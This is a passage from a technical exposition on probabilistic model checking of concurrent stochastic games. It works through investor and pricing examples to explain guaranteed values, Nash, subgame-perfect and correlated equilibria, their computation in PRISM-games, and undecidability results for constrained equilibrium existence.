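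In a turn-based game the matrix has a single row or column, and its value is the smallest or largest entry. In a concurrent game the checker may have to solve a linear program for every state in every round, which Parker (2020), in *Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, calls the main bottleneck.

Costs such as rent are negative rewards. If a state has a negative reward, Kwiatkowska and colleagues require that, whatever the players do, with probability 1 play from that state reaches either the goal or a state where nobody earns or pays anything any more. Otherwise the computed values can oscillate without converging. A model that charges sellers rent must therefore let the market close eventually.

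The same computation also produces a strategy, since the solution of each linear program includes the probabilities *x*ᵢ. Computing a strategy that achieves a stated goal is called strategy synthesis. The checker stores one set of probabilities for each state, or for each state and month if there is a deadline. Chen and colleagues describe how the user can then build the finished strategy into the model and check other properties of the result. An investor could check this way how likely the strategy with the best average is to end in a poor sale.

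### Why hiding a choice doesn't help a lone investor

Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that a lone investor gains nothing from moving at the same time as the market, and the matrix for one month shows why. *B* is the value of the game after a bar, *R* is the value of a successful reservation, and *W* is the value of waiting by choice.

| | Market bars | Market does not bar |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor reserves** | *B* | *R* |
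| **Investor waits** | *B* | *W* |

The two numbers in the first column are equal because a barred investor is in the same position whether or not it tried to reserve. The investor should therefore choose the action that gives the larger of *R* and *W*, since choosing at random would only give it an average of the two. The market compares *B* with that larger number, which it can do without seeing the investor's choice.

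The earlier example had no such column. Investor 1 wanted to choose the month the rival didn't, while the rival wanted to choose the same month as investor 1. Adding a second investor creates this kind of conflict in the futures market.

### Two investors and a hostile market

Kwiatkowska and colleagues built the two-investor model in 2018 and extended the analysis in 2020. Each month, both investors decide whether to reserve, and the market simultaneously decides whom to bar. If both investors cash in during the same month, each makes a smaller profit. For comparison, the study includes a turn-based version in which the investors decide one after the other, in an order the market picks, and the market then decides whom to bar, knowing both decisions.

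The query about investor 1 treats investor 2 and the market as acting together against investor 1. Over three months, investor 1 can guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 in the turn-based game and about 4.33 in the concurrent one. The concurrent profit is roughly 15 per cent higher entirely because investor 2 can't see investor 1's choice in time to copy it.

A short calculation reproduces both numbers. It assumes that the shares start at $5 with an even chance of rising and a cap of $10, as in PRISM's file for one investor, and that each investor loses a quarter of its profit if both sell at the same time. The market can't bar anyone in the first month, so investor 1's expected profit from reserving then is $5.00 if the rival waits and $3.75 if the rival reserves too.

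If investor 1 waits while the rival reserves, the rival is soon out of the game and only the market is left to fear. After one month the shares stand at $6 or $4, and the probability *p* of a further rise is 0.6 or 0.4. These four cases are equally likely:

| Situation after one month | Expected price if investor 1 reserves now | Expected price if the market bars it for a month |
|---|---|---|
| $6, *p* = 0.6 | 6.20 | 6.33 |
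| $6, *p* = 0.4 | 5.80 | 5.53 |
| $4, *p* = 0.6 | 4.20 | 4.47 |
| $4, *p* = 0.4 | 3.80 | 3.67 |

When *p* is 0.4, a hostile market bars the investor because the shares are likely to fall during the delay. The smaller numbers in the four rows average $4.90.

If both investors wait in the first month, investor 1 is in a worse position. It can't safely wait again, because the market could then bar it in the third month, its last chance. The rival can therefore predict when investor 1 will reserve and do the same, which leaves investor 1 with three quarters of $4.90, or about $3.68. The first month is now a matrix game like the small example:

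| | Rival reserves | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor 1 reserves** | 3.75 | 5.00 |
| **Investor 1 waits** | 4.90 | 3.68 |

In the turn-based game, the rival sees investor 1's choice and copies it. Reserving then brings $3.75 and waiting brings $3.68, so investor 1 reserves at once. In the concurrent game, the linear program gives a reserving probability of 0.495 and a value of $4.33. Both results match the published ones.

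This is the full strategy that the checker synthesised for investor 1:

- In the first month, reserve with probability 0.495.
- In the second month, reserve for certain if the rival has cashed in. Otherwise reserve with probability 0.965 or 0.954, depending on how the shares have moved.
- In the third month, reserve for certain, because it is the last chance.

The odd-looking probabilities in the second month don't seem to matter. On the assumptions above, reserving for certain that month would guarantee just as much, and the linear program happened to return one of several equally good answers. The near-even split in the first month raises the guarantee, since an investor who reserved for certain then could guarantee only $3.75.

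The study also considers the case where both investors work together against the market. When they aim only to maximise investor 1's profit, the turn-based and concurrent games give the same result. The second investor can help only by not reserving at the same time as investor 1, which doesn't require secrecy. By the arithmetic above, the two can then guarantee investor 1 a profit of $5.00 over three months.

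When the two aim for combined profit, they do better in the concurrent game, given enough months. The market may know that it is a good month for one of them to reserve, but not which one will, so it may bar the wrong one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues found the same advantage under other payment schemes, including one that rewards later sales.

Even without that advantage, two investors can guarantee a higher total profit by cooperating. If one reserves in the first month and the other in the second, they make at least $5.00 + $4.90 = $9.90 together, whereas two investors who each plan separately for the worst case can count on only $8.66 in total. But a coalition's guarantee assumes that its members can coordinate. To choose unpredictably which of them reserves, they need a random draw that both can see but the market can't. Two investors who each toss their own coin will sometimes both reserve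 or both wait.

Simultaneous moves can also help an agent that the others want to stop. Kwiatkowska and colleagues model a user who buys services from three providers, which warn each other about customers who don't pay. In the turn-based version, each purchase ends before the next begins. In the concurrent version, the user can order from several providers at once, before any warning arrives, and so get more services without paying. The user gets fewer unpaid services when each unpaid bill causes a greater loss of trust.

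### How far to rely on the guarantee

A guaranteed value is attractive because it assumes little about the other agents. Investor 1 can guarantee $4.33 without knowing what its rival wants, how well it plays, or whether it has a secret arrangement with the market. The assumption that opponents are hostile is also sometimes accurate. Two of the case studies by Kwiatkowska and colleagues concern an attacker who jams radio channels and one who tries to evade an intrusion detection system, and neither has any reason to cooperate.

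The $4.33 guarantee holds only if rivals can't predict the coin flip. If a trading program's random numbers are predictable, its rivals can know its move before choosing theirs, as in the turn-based game, and its guarantee falls to $3.75.

The guaranteed profit is also only an average. In the small example, an investor who tosses the coin may sell in month 1 together with the rival and get 2. An investor who needs at least 3 should always sell in month 2, even though this lowers the average guarantee to 3. The checker can find this strategy only if the analyst asks for the probability of earning at least 3 instead of the expected profit.

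A more serious objection is that rivals are seldom this hostile. In the query about investor 1, investor 2 gives up its own profit whenever that hurts investor 1. It may sell in the same month as investor 1, which reduces both profits and which a rival trying to make money would rather avoid. Santos (2020), in *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties*, calls the worst case "an overly strong assumption" in many settings, since rational agents may do better by collaborating.

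How far the guaranteed profit falls below what an agent could otherwise get depends on how much harm the opponents can do. In PRISM's figures, a lone investor who starts at $5 gets at most about 5 per cent less from a hostile market than from one that bars the investor at random. The gap is larger with a second investor, where investor 1 can guarantee $4.33 against a hostile rival and $5.00 with a helpful one. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, two robots cross a ten-by-ten grid from opposite corners. If one robot tries to get in the other's way, the other can guarantee only about a 0.94 probability of arriving without a collision. If both just want to arrive safely, each can do so with probability 1.

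The hostile assumption understates what is attainable and can also make an agent play badly. In the small example, the fair coin earns investor 1 exactly 3.5 on average, whatever the rival does. If the rival always sells in month 1, out of habit or because it needs the cash, investor 1 could earn 5 by selling in month 2, but would still average only 3.5 by sticking with the coin. Investor 1 can sensibly treat 3.5 as a minimum, rejecting any plan that offers less while remaining free to look for one that offers more.

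The profit that a price-setting seller can guarantee may be very low. In the first pricing game it is 3 a month, half of what each seller earns when both charge high. A longer game doesn't raise this monthly guarantee, because a hostile rival will charge low every month despite any retaliation.

The guaranteed profit also depends on which prices the modeller allows the rival to charge. In the market with 1,000 customers and a unit cost of 1, a seller can guarantee a profit of 234 by charging 1.50 if the only prices are 1.50 and 1.75. If the modeller adds a price of 1.00, equal to the unit cost, a hostile rival will choose it. The seller who charges 1.50 then keeps only 117 customers, and its guaranteed profit drops to 59. A rival that wanted a profit would not charge 1.00, because it earns nothing at that price. To rule out such behaviour, the model has to include the rival's objective as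 well as its possible actions.

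## When can competing agents reach a profitable equilibrium?

To model rivals that want a profit of their own, the analyst gives every agent a separate objective and asks for an equilibrium instead of a guarantee. For two investors in the futures market, the PRISM-games query looks like this:

```
<<investor1:investor2>>max=? (R{"profit1"}[F "cashed_in1"] + R{"profit2"}[F "cashed_in2"])
```

The colon separates the two sides, each of which maximises its own reward. Among the equilibria, `max` selects the one with the largest sum of rewards. A plan that earns the investors more in total isn't an equilibrium if one of them would do better by abandoning it.

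Agents with separate objectives can end up cooperating or in conflict. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2019), in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, describe two users who share a radio channel and each have enough energy for one transmission. Simultaneous transmissions interfere and may fail. If each user only wants its message to get through, one waits for the other and both succeed. If each wants to be among the first to succeed, the only equilibrium is for both to transmit at once.

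### A game with two matrices

When the agents have separate objectives, each cell holds two numbers instead of one, so the model checker must solve a pair of matrices in every state.

This example uses the futures market over three months, with the same starting values as before and the same loss of a quarter of the profit when both investors sell in the same month. It leaves out the bars to keep the arithmetic short. Neither investor has reserved in the first month, the shares have risen to $6, and they will rise again with probability 0.6. Reserving now brings $6.20 on average, and reserving in the third and last month brings $6.33. Each cell gives investor 1's profit, then investor 2's.

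| | Investor 2 reserves now | Investor 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor 1 reserves now** | 4.65, 4.65 | 6.20, 6.33 |
| **Investor 1 waits** | 6.33, 6.20 | 4.75, 4.75 |

This game has three equilibria. In two of them, the investors choose different months. In the third, both choose at random and expect about $5.48 each, because they sometimes choose the same month.

To find all three, the checker uses the fact that in an equilibrium a player only takes actions that are as good as any other. Write *u* for investor 1's expected profit, *x*ᵢ for the probability of its action *i*, and *e*ᵢ for what action *i* earns against investor 2's strategy. Then, for every action,

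*e*ᵢ ≤ *u* and *x*ᵢ × (*u* − *e*ᵢ) = 0.

The second condition means that an action is either unused or earns the full *u*. Investor 2 has matching conditions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues pass all of them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic constraints. Each time the solver finds an equilibrium, the checker adds a constraint that excludes it and runs the solver again, until none are left. It then keeps the equilibrium with the largest sum.

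Here two equilibria tie at 12.53. PRISM-games breaks ties in favour of player 1, or in favour of player 2 if player 1 gets the same in all. So investor 1 waits and gets the $6.33. The other three situations that can arise after one month have the same structure, and investor 1 gets the better month in each. On average, investor 1 then makes $5.10 and investor 2 $4.90.

Backward induction means solving the last decisions first and using the results as payoffs for earlier ones. Those averages therefore go into the matrices for the first month:

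| | Investor 2 reserves | Investor 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor 1 reserves** | 3.75, 3.75 | 5.00, 5.10 |
| **Investor 1 waits** | 5.10, 5.00 | 5.10, 4.90 |

In the only equilibrium now, investor 2 reserves at once and investor 1 waits. Both make at least $5.00, compared with the $4.33 that each could guarantee against a hostile rival and a hostile market, though part of the difference comes from leaving out the bars. Investor 1's extra ten cents come entirely from the tie-breaking rule. Investor 1 can wait in the first month because the rule will favour it in the second. If the rule favoured investor 2, the investors' strategies and profits would be swapped.

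Listing every equilibrium can take a long time. With *n* actions each, there are (2ⁿ − 1)² ways to choose which actions the two players use, which is 9 for two actions each, over a million for ten, and more than 4.2 billion for sixteen. In one family of test games with twelve actions per player, the solver found 523,251 equilibria and took almost two hours on a single pair of matrices. The checker saves some work by first discarding any action that is worse than another whatever the rival does. It can't discard an action that is never better than another but sometimes equally good, because the equilibrium with the largest sum may use it.

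Even when each player has only two actions, solving a model with many states can take a long time. An equilibrium query for two investors over eighteen months took about 73 minutes on a model with 467,497 states. With three or more separate players, the equilibrium conditions also become nonlinear because they multiply together the probabilities of different opponents' actions.

Once investor 1 has cashed in, its profit is fixed, so the checker treats it as helping investor 2 from then on. This shortcut speeds up the computation and gives the largest combined profit, but in a real market, a firm that has met its own target may not want to help a competitor.

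### Investors under random bars

Kwiatkowska and colleagues studied two investors in a market that bars each of them at random, with probability 0.1 in one version and 0.5 in the other. Because the market acts at random, only the investors are players. In both versions, the researchers compared a pair of investors who have the same profit rule with a pair in which investor 1 earns more from late sales and investor 2 earns more from early ones.

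The investors' equilibrium profits are higher when they have more months and when bars are rarer. This is probably because they profit by reserving in different months, and a bar disrupts that plan. Suppose one investor plans to reserve this month and the other next month. If the market bars the first investor, both will want next month. That happens one time in ten in the first version and half the time in the second. Having more months makes it easier for them to rearrange their plans.

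When the profit rules differ, the checker finds these strategies:

- The investor who gains from early sales tries to reserve in the first month. If the market bars it, it reserves in the second, when the market can't bar it again.
- The investor who gains from late sales waits until the shares become more likely to fall, or until the month before last. It doesn't wait for the final month, because a bar would then leave it with nothing.

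These investors want different months, so they have little reason to collide. Investors with the same profit rule have to divide the months between them, and the equations don't determine who gets which, because swapping the investors' profits gives another equilibrium with the same sum.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared equilibrium strategies with strategies built for the worst case in all their case studies. At least one player always did better in equilibrium, and in almost every case no player did worse. But the improvement depends on the other player also following the equilibrium. For example, an investor who leaves the first month to a rival gains nothing if the rival also waits and then picks the same month as the investor.

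### Equilibrium in every state

An equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose seller B threatens to sell at cost forever if seller A undercuts it. If A believes this, A keeps its price high, B never has to act, and neither gains by changing strategy. But if A did undercut B, B would give up all its future profit by carrying out the threat.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it must be an equilibrium from every state, including states that play never reaches. PRISM-games computes only equilibria of this kind. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, this restriction is practical because backward induction solves the game in every state anyway.

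If there is no deadline, the checker uses value iteration and the result is approximate. When Kwiatkowska and colleagues published the extended method in 2020, nobody knew whether exact equilibria always exist for objectives with an unlimited horizon. They therefore look for an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. If ε is one cent, for example, an investor might still gain half a cent. Such equilibria exist for every ε above zero. As with guarantees, the program's stopping rule doesn't prove that the values are accurate, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues calculated ε for the strategies they obtained and found that it was zero in every case study.

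The method also requires the game to end. For a query about rewards, play must reach each player's goal with probability 1 from every state, whatever the players do. Such a game is a type of stopping game. A market meets this condition if it closes with some fixed probability each month, but not if the sellers could keep trading forever.

Otherwise, value iteration may not converge, as an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues shows. Two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or wait. If player 1 ends it, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3. If player 2 ends it, player 1 gets 6 and player 2 gets 1. (These are the published payoffs multiplied by three.) Each player would like the other to end the game, and value iteration alternates between two sets of values.

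Adding a chance that the game closes does not always fix this. Suppose that whenever a player waits, the game closes with probability 0.01 and pays nothing, which makes it a stopping game. In the first round of value iteration, waiting is worth nothing, so each player ends the game on its own turn. In the second, each expects the other to end it, so both wait. In the third, each finds that the other would wait, and ends the game rather than risk the 1 per cent chance of getting nothing. The fourth round is the same as the second, so the values never converge, although Kwiatkowska and colleagues state that they always do in stopping games. A user would at least notice, because the program would never reach an answer.

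### The pricing game, repeated

The two sellers from the first pricing table earn 6 each if both charge high and 3 each if both charge low. A seller that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 8 and leaves the rival with 1. Now let them meet every month, and after each month let the market continue with probability δ and otherwise close for good. (From here on, δ stands for this probability and not for the transition function.)

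Suppose that both sellers follow the same rule: charge high as long as nobody has ever charged low, and charge low for ever once somebody has. If both follow it, each expects

6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6 / (1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts earns 8 this month and 3 in every later month, or

8 + 3δ / (1 − δ).

Undercutting doesn't increase profit if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 6 ≥ 8 − 5δ, so δ must be at least 0.4. A δ of 0.4 corresponds to a market that closes with probability 0.6 each month and lasts one and two-thirds months on average, so in this game agents can sustain high prices even when they expect the market to close soon.

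At δ = 0.5, charging high is worth 12 to each seller and undercutting is worth 11, so high prices are stable. Against a hostile rival, a seller could guarantee itself only 6 (3 a month for an average of two months), half of what high prices are worth.

The sellers would also carry out the threat. After somebody has charged low, a seller that goes back to the high price alone earns 1 instead of 3 and gains nothing from it later. The strategies are therefore an equilibrium from every state. A milder punishment of two months of low prices would also work, because it costs the undercutting seller 3 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 2.25 in expectation, more than the 2 it gains. One month would not be enough, because it costs only 1.5.

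For any pair of prices with this structure, the threshold is

δ ≥ (profit from undercutting − profit at high prices) / (profit from undercutting − profit at low prices).

In the market with 1,000 customers, where undercutting adds only 16 to a profit of 317, this comes to 16/99, or about 0.16. High prices are easier to sustain in this market because a seller gains so little by undercutting.

### Why value iteration misses the high price

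One would expect the checker to report this equilibrium, since it searches for the largest sum. To make it possible for the checker to find it, we add a state that is "clean" until a seller first charges low and "broken" from then on. A third state represents a closed market, and δ is 0.5. The market eventually closes whatever the sellers do, so the stopping assumption holds.

Value iteration starts from zero, so in the first round the matrices contain only this month's profits. The only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge low, which gives each seller a value of 3 in "clean" and in "broken".

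In the second round, the checker adds half of 3 to every cell:

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 7.5, 7.5 | 2.5, 9.5 |
| **A charges low** | 9.5, 2.5 | 4.5, 4.5 |

Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change what either seller prefers, so both charge low again and the value becomes 4.5. The following rounds give 5.25, 5.625 and so on, approaching 6. The state records past undercutting, but "clean" and "broken" have equal values in every round, so undercutting doesn't reduce a seller's value in the next round.

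This happens because the first *n* rounds of value iteration solve a market that is certain to close after *n* months. In the last month neither seller has to fear retaliation, so both charge low. They then have nothing to lose by charging low in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Adding more sellers would not help. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020), the only equilibrium of a single round is again for everyone to defect.

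The last month matters, even though the market is very unlikely to reach it, because subgame perfection applies in every state. With δ = 0.5, the market has about one chance in 500,000 of reaching month 20, so a plan to undercut only in that month is worth less than a hundred-thousandth to a seller at the start. But a seller that has reached month 20, and knows it is the last, gains 2 by undercutting.

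The equations themselves do allow the high price. Suppose that "clean" is worth 12 to each seller and "broken" is worth 6. The matrices for "clean" are then:

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 12, 12 | 4, 11 |
| **A charges low** | 11, 4 | 6, 6 |

The game is now a stag hunt, with one equilibrium where both sellers charge high and another where both charge low. The rule of taking the largest sum selects the first, which confirms the value 12. In "broken", the sellers charge low and get 6, as assumed. So the update has at least two solutions, and starting from zero leads to the lower one.

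In their published proof, Kwiatkowska and colleagues argue that after enough rounds the strategies form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium with the largest sum. In this game the strategies do form a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, because charging low every month is an equilibrium from every state. But its sum is not the largest, since the sellers get 12 in total and another equilibrium would give them 24. Kwiatkowska and colleagues infer that the sum is largest for the whole game because the checker takes the largest sum in each state. That inference fails when a good outcome in one state is possible only because of a bad outcome in another.

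The same thing can happen with a fixed deadline, where the method involves no approximation. Suppose the market lasts two months and sellers can also charge a third price, equal to cost. A seller at this price always earns 0, and a seller that charges more than a rival selling at cost sells nothing and loses 1 on unsold stock. In the second month, both charging low is an equilibrium worth 3 each, and both selling at cost is another, worth 0. The sellers can therefore both charge high in the first month and threaten to sell at cost in the second if anybody undercuts. A seller earns 6 + 3 = 9 by keeping to this plan and 8 + 0 = 8 by undercutting. Backward induction keeps only the better second-month equilibrium, which removes the threat, so the checker reports 6 for each seller instead of 9.

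A regulator should therefore be careful with a result at the competitive level, which proves that competitive pricing is an equilibrium but not that it is the only one. The computed equilibrium and the guaranteed value are both 6 here, and this match is easy to mistake for evidence that no other equilibrium exists.

A checker can still confirm a collusive equilibrium if somebody proposes one. The analyst writes seller B's rule into the model, which leaves A as the only decision-maker, and computes A's largest expected profit. Value iteration gives 8, 10, 11, 11.5 and so on, approaching 12, which is what A earns by also following the rule. To complete the check, the analyst repeats the calculation for B, and runs both calculations from "broken" as well as "clean". Finding a candidate is harder, because there are infinitely many strategies with memory, and for games in general no algorithm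 can always decide whether a suitable one exists. Santos's list of possible extensions to PRISM-games includes other ways of selecting equilibria and support for models that discount future rewards.

### Choosing among equilibria

The largest total profit is one of several possible criteria for choosing an equilibrium, and it can make a result look more definite than it is. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* gives an example in which three players each have €10 and can invest none, half or all of it in a common pot. The pot grows by a factor *f*, and the players share it equally. At *f* = 2, a player gets back two-thirds of every euro it invests, so nobody invests. At *f* = 3, a player gets back exactly what it invests, and each of the other two gains the same amount. Kwiatkowska and colleagues name two equilibria for this case, investing everything and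 investing nothing. Under their payoff formula, every other combination is also an equilibrium, because no player's choice affects its own profit. The largest total profit comes from full investment, which earns each player €20, but at *f* = 2.99 the only equilibrium is to invest nothing.

The sum also doesn't reflect how the players divide it. Payoffs of 10 and 1 rank above payoffs of 5 and 5 because they total 11 rather than 10. In equilibrium, the player who gets 1 can't do better by changing strategy alone, but it has good reason to hold out for a different equilibrium. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a second criterion, social fairness, which selects the equilibrium with the smallest difference between the best-off and worst-off players.

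Choosing an equilibrium for fairness alone can leave every agent worse off. In one of their examples, three cars meet at an intersection. A car that gets across scores 5, a car that gives way scores −5, two cars that give way to each other score −10, and at least one car in an accident scores −1,000. In the equilibrium with the largest total score, two cars go while the third waits, for scores of 5, −5 and 5. In the fairest Nash equilibrium, all three give way almost all the time, and each scores between −9.3 and −9.9.

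The cars do much better with a shared signal. It sends the first and third cars across half the time and the second car across the other half, so each car scores 0 on average.

### What a shared signal adds

In a correlated equilibrium, a random draw picks a combination of actions, each player learns its own part, and no player gains by doing something else. A traffic light works this way because drivers want to obey it as long as the others do. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, in which each player's action is drawn independently.

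Suppose two sellers each decide whether to hold their price or run a promotion:

| | B holds | B promotes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A promotes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A promotion pays only if the rival doesn't run one too. In two Nash equilibria, one seller promotes and the other doesn't, and their payoffs total 9. In a third, each seller holds with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of about 4.67, for a total of about 9.33.

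For a correlated equilibrium, the unknowns are the probabilities of the four cells. Write *p*(hold, promote) for the probability that the signal tells A to hold and B to promote, and likewise for the others. The linear program maximises the expected total

12 *p*(hold, hold) + 9 *p*(hold, promote) + 9 *p*(promote, hold)

subject to

- (6 − 7) *p*(hold, hold) + (2 − 0) *p*(hold, promote) ≥ 0, so that A obeys when told to hold,
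- (7 − 6) *p*(promote, hold) + (0 − 2) *p*(promote, promote) ≥ 0, so that A obeys when told to promote,
- the same two conditions for B,
- probabilities that add up to 1, with none below zero.

In the best solution, the recommendation is for both sellers to hold half the time, for only A to promote a quarter of the time, and for only B to promote the remaining quarter. Each seller then expects 5.25, for a total of 10.5. Larger games have one such condition for every player and every pair of actions, comparing the recommended action with an alternative.

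The program finds the best solution directly, so the checker doesn't have to list all the equilibria. In a test with two players and ten actions each, Kwiatkowska and colleagues needed 5.8 seconds to find the best Nash equilibrium and 0.07 seconds to find the best correlated one. With three investors in the futures market, the search for Nash equilibria timed out, while finding the correlated equilibrium with the largest sum of returns took 79 seconds for a five-month model. A signal can also raise the investors' returns, and requiring fairness reduces some of those returns only slightly. But fair equilibria take longer to compute. For two investors in an eight-month model, the time rose from 48 seconds to 40 minutes.

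In the promotion game, unlike at an intersection, the signal must not reveal B's recommendation to A. If A knew that both were told to hold, it would promote and earn 7 instead of 6. A coin toss that both sellers can see is therefore not enough. They need a third party to draw the recommendations and tell each seller only its own. A warehouse operator could do this for its robots. Sellers would need something like a common adviser or a shared pricing service.

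Whether such an adviser could raise prices depends on the game. It could not in the one-shot pricing game, because a seller told to charge high would earn 2 more by charging low, whatever its rival had been told. The linear program therefore assigns zero probability to every recommendation of a high price. In the promotion game, the adviser raises the sellers' total by 1.17 over the best they can reach without one. An analyst who wants to know what a shared pricing service could do for competing sellers can compute both equilibria and compare them. The correlated equilibrium doesn't apply to sellers who set prices separately, because it assumes a coordinator.

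## Can a computer always decide whether such an equilibrium exists?

A checker confirmed that the two sellers can sustain high prices, but a person first had to propose a rule for them to follow. A regulator would rather give a program a model of the market and a profit level, and get a yes-or-no answer.

This is the constrained existence problem. The input is a game with a lower bound *x*ᵢ and an upper bound *y*ᵢ for every player *i*. The question is whether the game has a Nash equilibrium in which

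*x*ᵢ ≤ expected payoff of player *i* ≤ *y*ᵢ, for every player *i*.

"Can both sellers earn at least 10 in equilibrium?" is an instance of this problem, with lower bounds of 10 and upper bounds too high to matter. In the repeated pricing game that continues each month with probability δ = 0.5, the answer is yes, because both can earn 12. Setting a newcomer's upper bound to zero changes the question to whether the established sellers can keep it from making a profit.

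The bounds make the problem hard. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) study turn-based games in which each player either wins or loses, and prove that every such game has at least one equilibrium. But they point out that an earlier algorithm for finding one may return an equilibrium in which everyone is certain to lose, even if there is another in which everyone is certain to win.

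### No program can answer for every game

Ummels and Wojtczak prove that the constrained existence problem is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer in finite time for every game. This holds even if the question is only whether one particular player can win with probability 1 in some equilibrium. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, add that the games in this proof are stopping games with ten players. The problem is therefore undecidable even if every game is certain to end.

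The proof uses two-counter machines, which are tiny programs with two whole-number counters. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2009), an earlier version of the work, lists their three kinds of instruction:

- Add 1 to a counter and go to a given instruction.
- If a counter is zero, go to one instruction. Otherwise subtract 1 and go to another.
- Halt.

These machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can, and no program can decide for every one of them whether it ever halts. Ummels and Wojtczak turn each machine into a game such that the machine runs forever if and only if the game has an equilibrium in which player 0 is certain to win. A program that could always decide whether such an equilibrium exists could therefore also decide whether any of these machines halts, so no such program exists.

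The game has finitely many states, but the counters have no upper limit. The players can represent them because strategies may depend on the whole history, and a probability can encode a number of any size. If 1/2ⁿ stands for *n*, for example, halving the probability adds 1 to the counter and doubling it subtracts 1. Player 0 updates the counters and player 1 chooses the instructions. The other eight players check the counters, four for each. Some of them gain by leaving the game if player 0 has made the counter too high, and others if player 0 has made it too low. Player 0 loses if anyone leaves, so in an equilibrium where player 0 is certain to win, the players must reproduce the machine's computation without error.

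The game is less likely to reach later steps, but the chance never becomes zero. An exact equilibrium has to hold at every step, so a program can't ignore even very late ones.

Searching through candidate strategies doesn't solve the problem either. A program could check all pure strategies with finite memory one by one. It would eventually find a suitable equilibrium in these strategies if one existed, but otherwise it would run forever. Some games also have suitable equilibria only in strategies with infinite memory, which this search would miss. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011), by the same two researchers, rules out even a program that answers yes whenever a suitable equilibrium exists and runs forever otherwise.

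The theorem rules out a method that works for all games, but people can still settle particular ones, as the two-seller calculation did. The proof needs ten players, so it doesn't settle the problem for two or three. A market that closes with the same probability every month is equivalent to one that never closes but in which sellers discount future profits. Brice notes that nobody knows whether the problem is decidable for discounted games, even when nothing in the game is random. The simplest repeated pricing games may therefore be easier to decide than the general theorem suggests.

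### Checking strategies that somebody proposes

Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one. The checker computes what each player earns if everyone follows the proposed strategies. Then, for each player in turn, it fixes the strategies of all the others and computes the most that this player could earn, as it did for seller A. The proposal is a Nash equilibrium if no player could earn more than it would by following the proposed strategies.

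Suppose somebody proposes a mild rule for the two sellers at δ = 0.5. After any undercutting, both charge low for one month and then return to the high price. Each seller earns 12 by following the rule. If B follows it, A does best by undercutting every time the high price comes back. That brings 8 at once and 3 in the punishment month if the market is still open, after which the cycle starts again. The value *V* of this plan satisfies

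*V* = 8 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × *V*,

so *V* is about 12.67. This is more than 12, so the rule is not an equilibrium. It is an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.67, the amount a seller can gain by breaking the rule.

Ummels and Wojtczak show that this check takes polynomial time for pure memoryless strategies, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. If only such strategies are allowed, a program can also decide whether such an equilibrium exists by trying them all. In the pricing game with the states "clean" and "broken", a strategy is one price for each state, so each seller has four strategies and there are 16 pairs. Exactly one pair, in which both sellers charge high in "clean" and low in "broken", is an equilibrium that pays both at least 10.

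Trying every combination of strategies soon becomes impractical. With ten prices and last month's prices as the state, there are 100 states and each seller has 10¹⁰⁰ pure memoryless strategies. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Such a method would also solve many other hard search problems quickly.

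If players may randomise, there are infinitely many memoryless strategies. A program can still decide the question by treating the unknown probabilities as variables and checking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution. The method needs only a polynomial amount of memory, so the problem is in the class PSPACE, but it may take exponential time. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and colleagues, 2025) studies an approximate version. According to Henzinger and Thejaswini, this version is at most one level above NP in the usual hierarchy of problem classes.

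Excluding memory rules out some good equilibria. Ummels and Wojtczak give a three-player game in which player 0 is certain to win in one equilibrium but has no chance of winning in any memoryless one. Player 0 must remember which of the other two players broke the arrangement in order to punish that player. Similarly, a seller must remember which rival broke an arrangement in order to retaliate against the right one.

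Even checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium can be slow if the strategies are compact programs. Ten sellers whose programs have ten memory states each can be in ten billion joint memory states. In *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026) measure the difficulty of checking relative to the length of the programs' short descriptions. In their games, each player wants to reach certain states before a fixed deadline. The deadline is written in binary, so a deadline of a million months takes only 20 digits.

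Checking whether strategies form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so no method can always do it in polynomial time. Checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, which makes it no harder and probably easier, even though a subgame-perfect equilibrium has to satisfy stricter conditions. To show that strategies are not subgame-perfect, it is enough to find one history after which one player gains by changing one action. This is not enough to rule out a Nash equilibrium, because the player may never want to reach that history, so the checker has to work out the player's best plan for the whole game.

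### Accepting an approximate answer

Henzinger and Thejaswini also give an algorithm that puts no limit on the players' memory. It solves an approximate version of the existence problem for stopping games. The user chooses an error ε and promises that one of two things is true:

- The game has an exact Nash equilibrium within the bounds.
- The game does not even have an ε-Nash equilibrium within the bounds after each bound has been loosened by ε.

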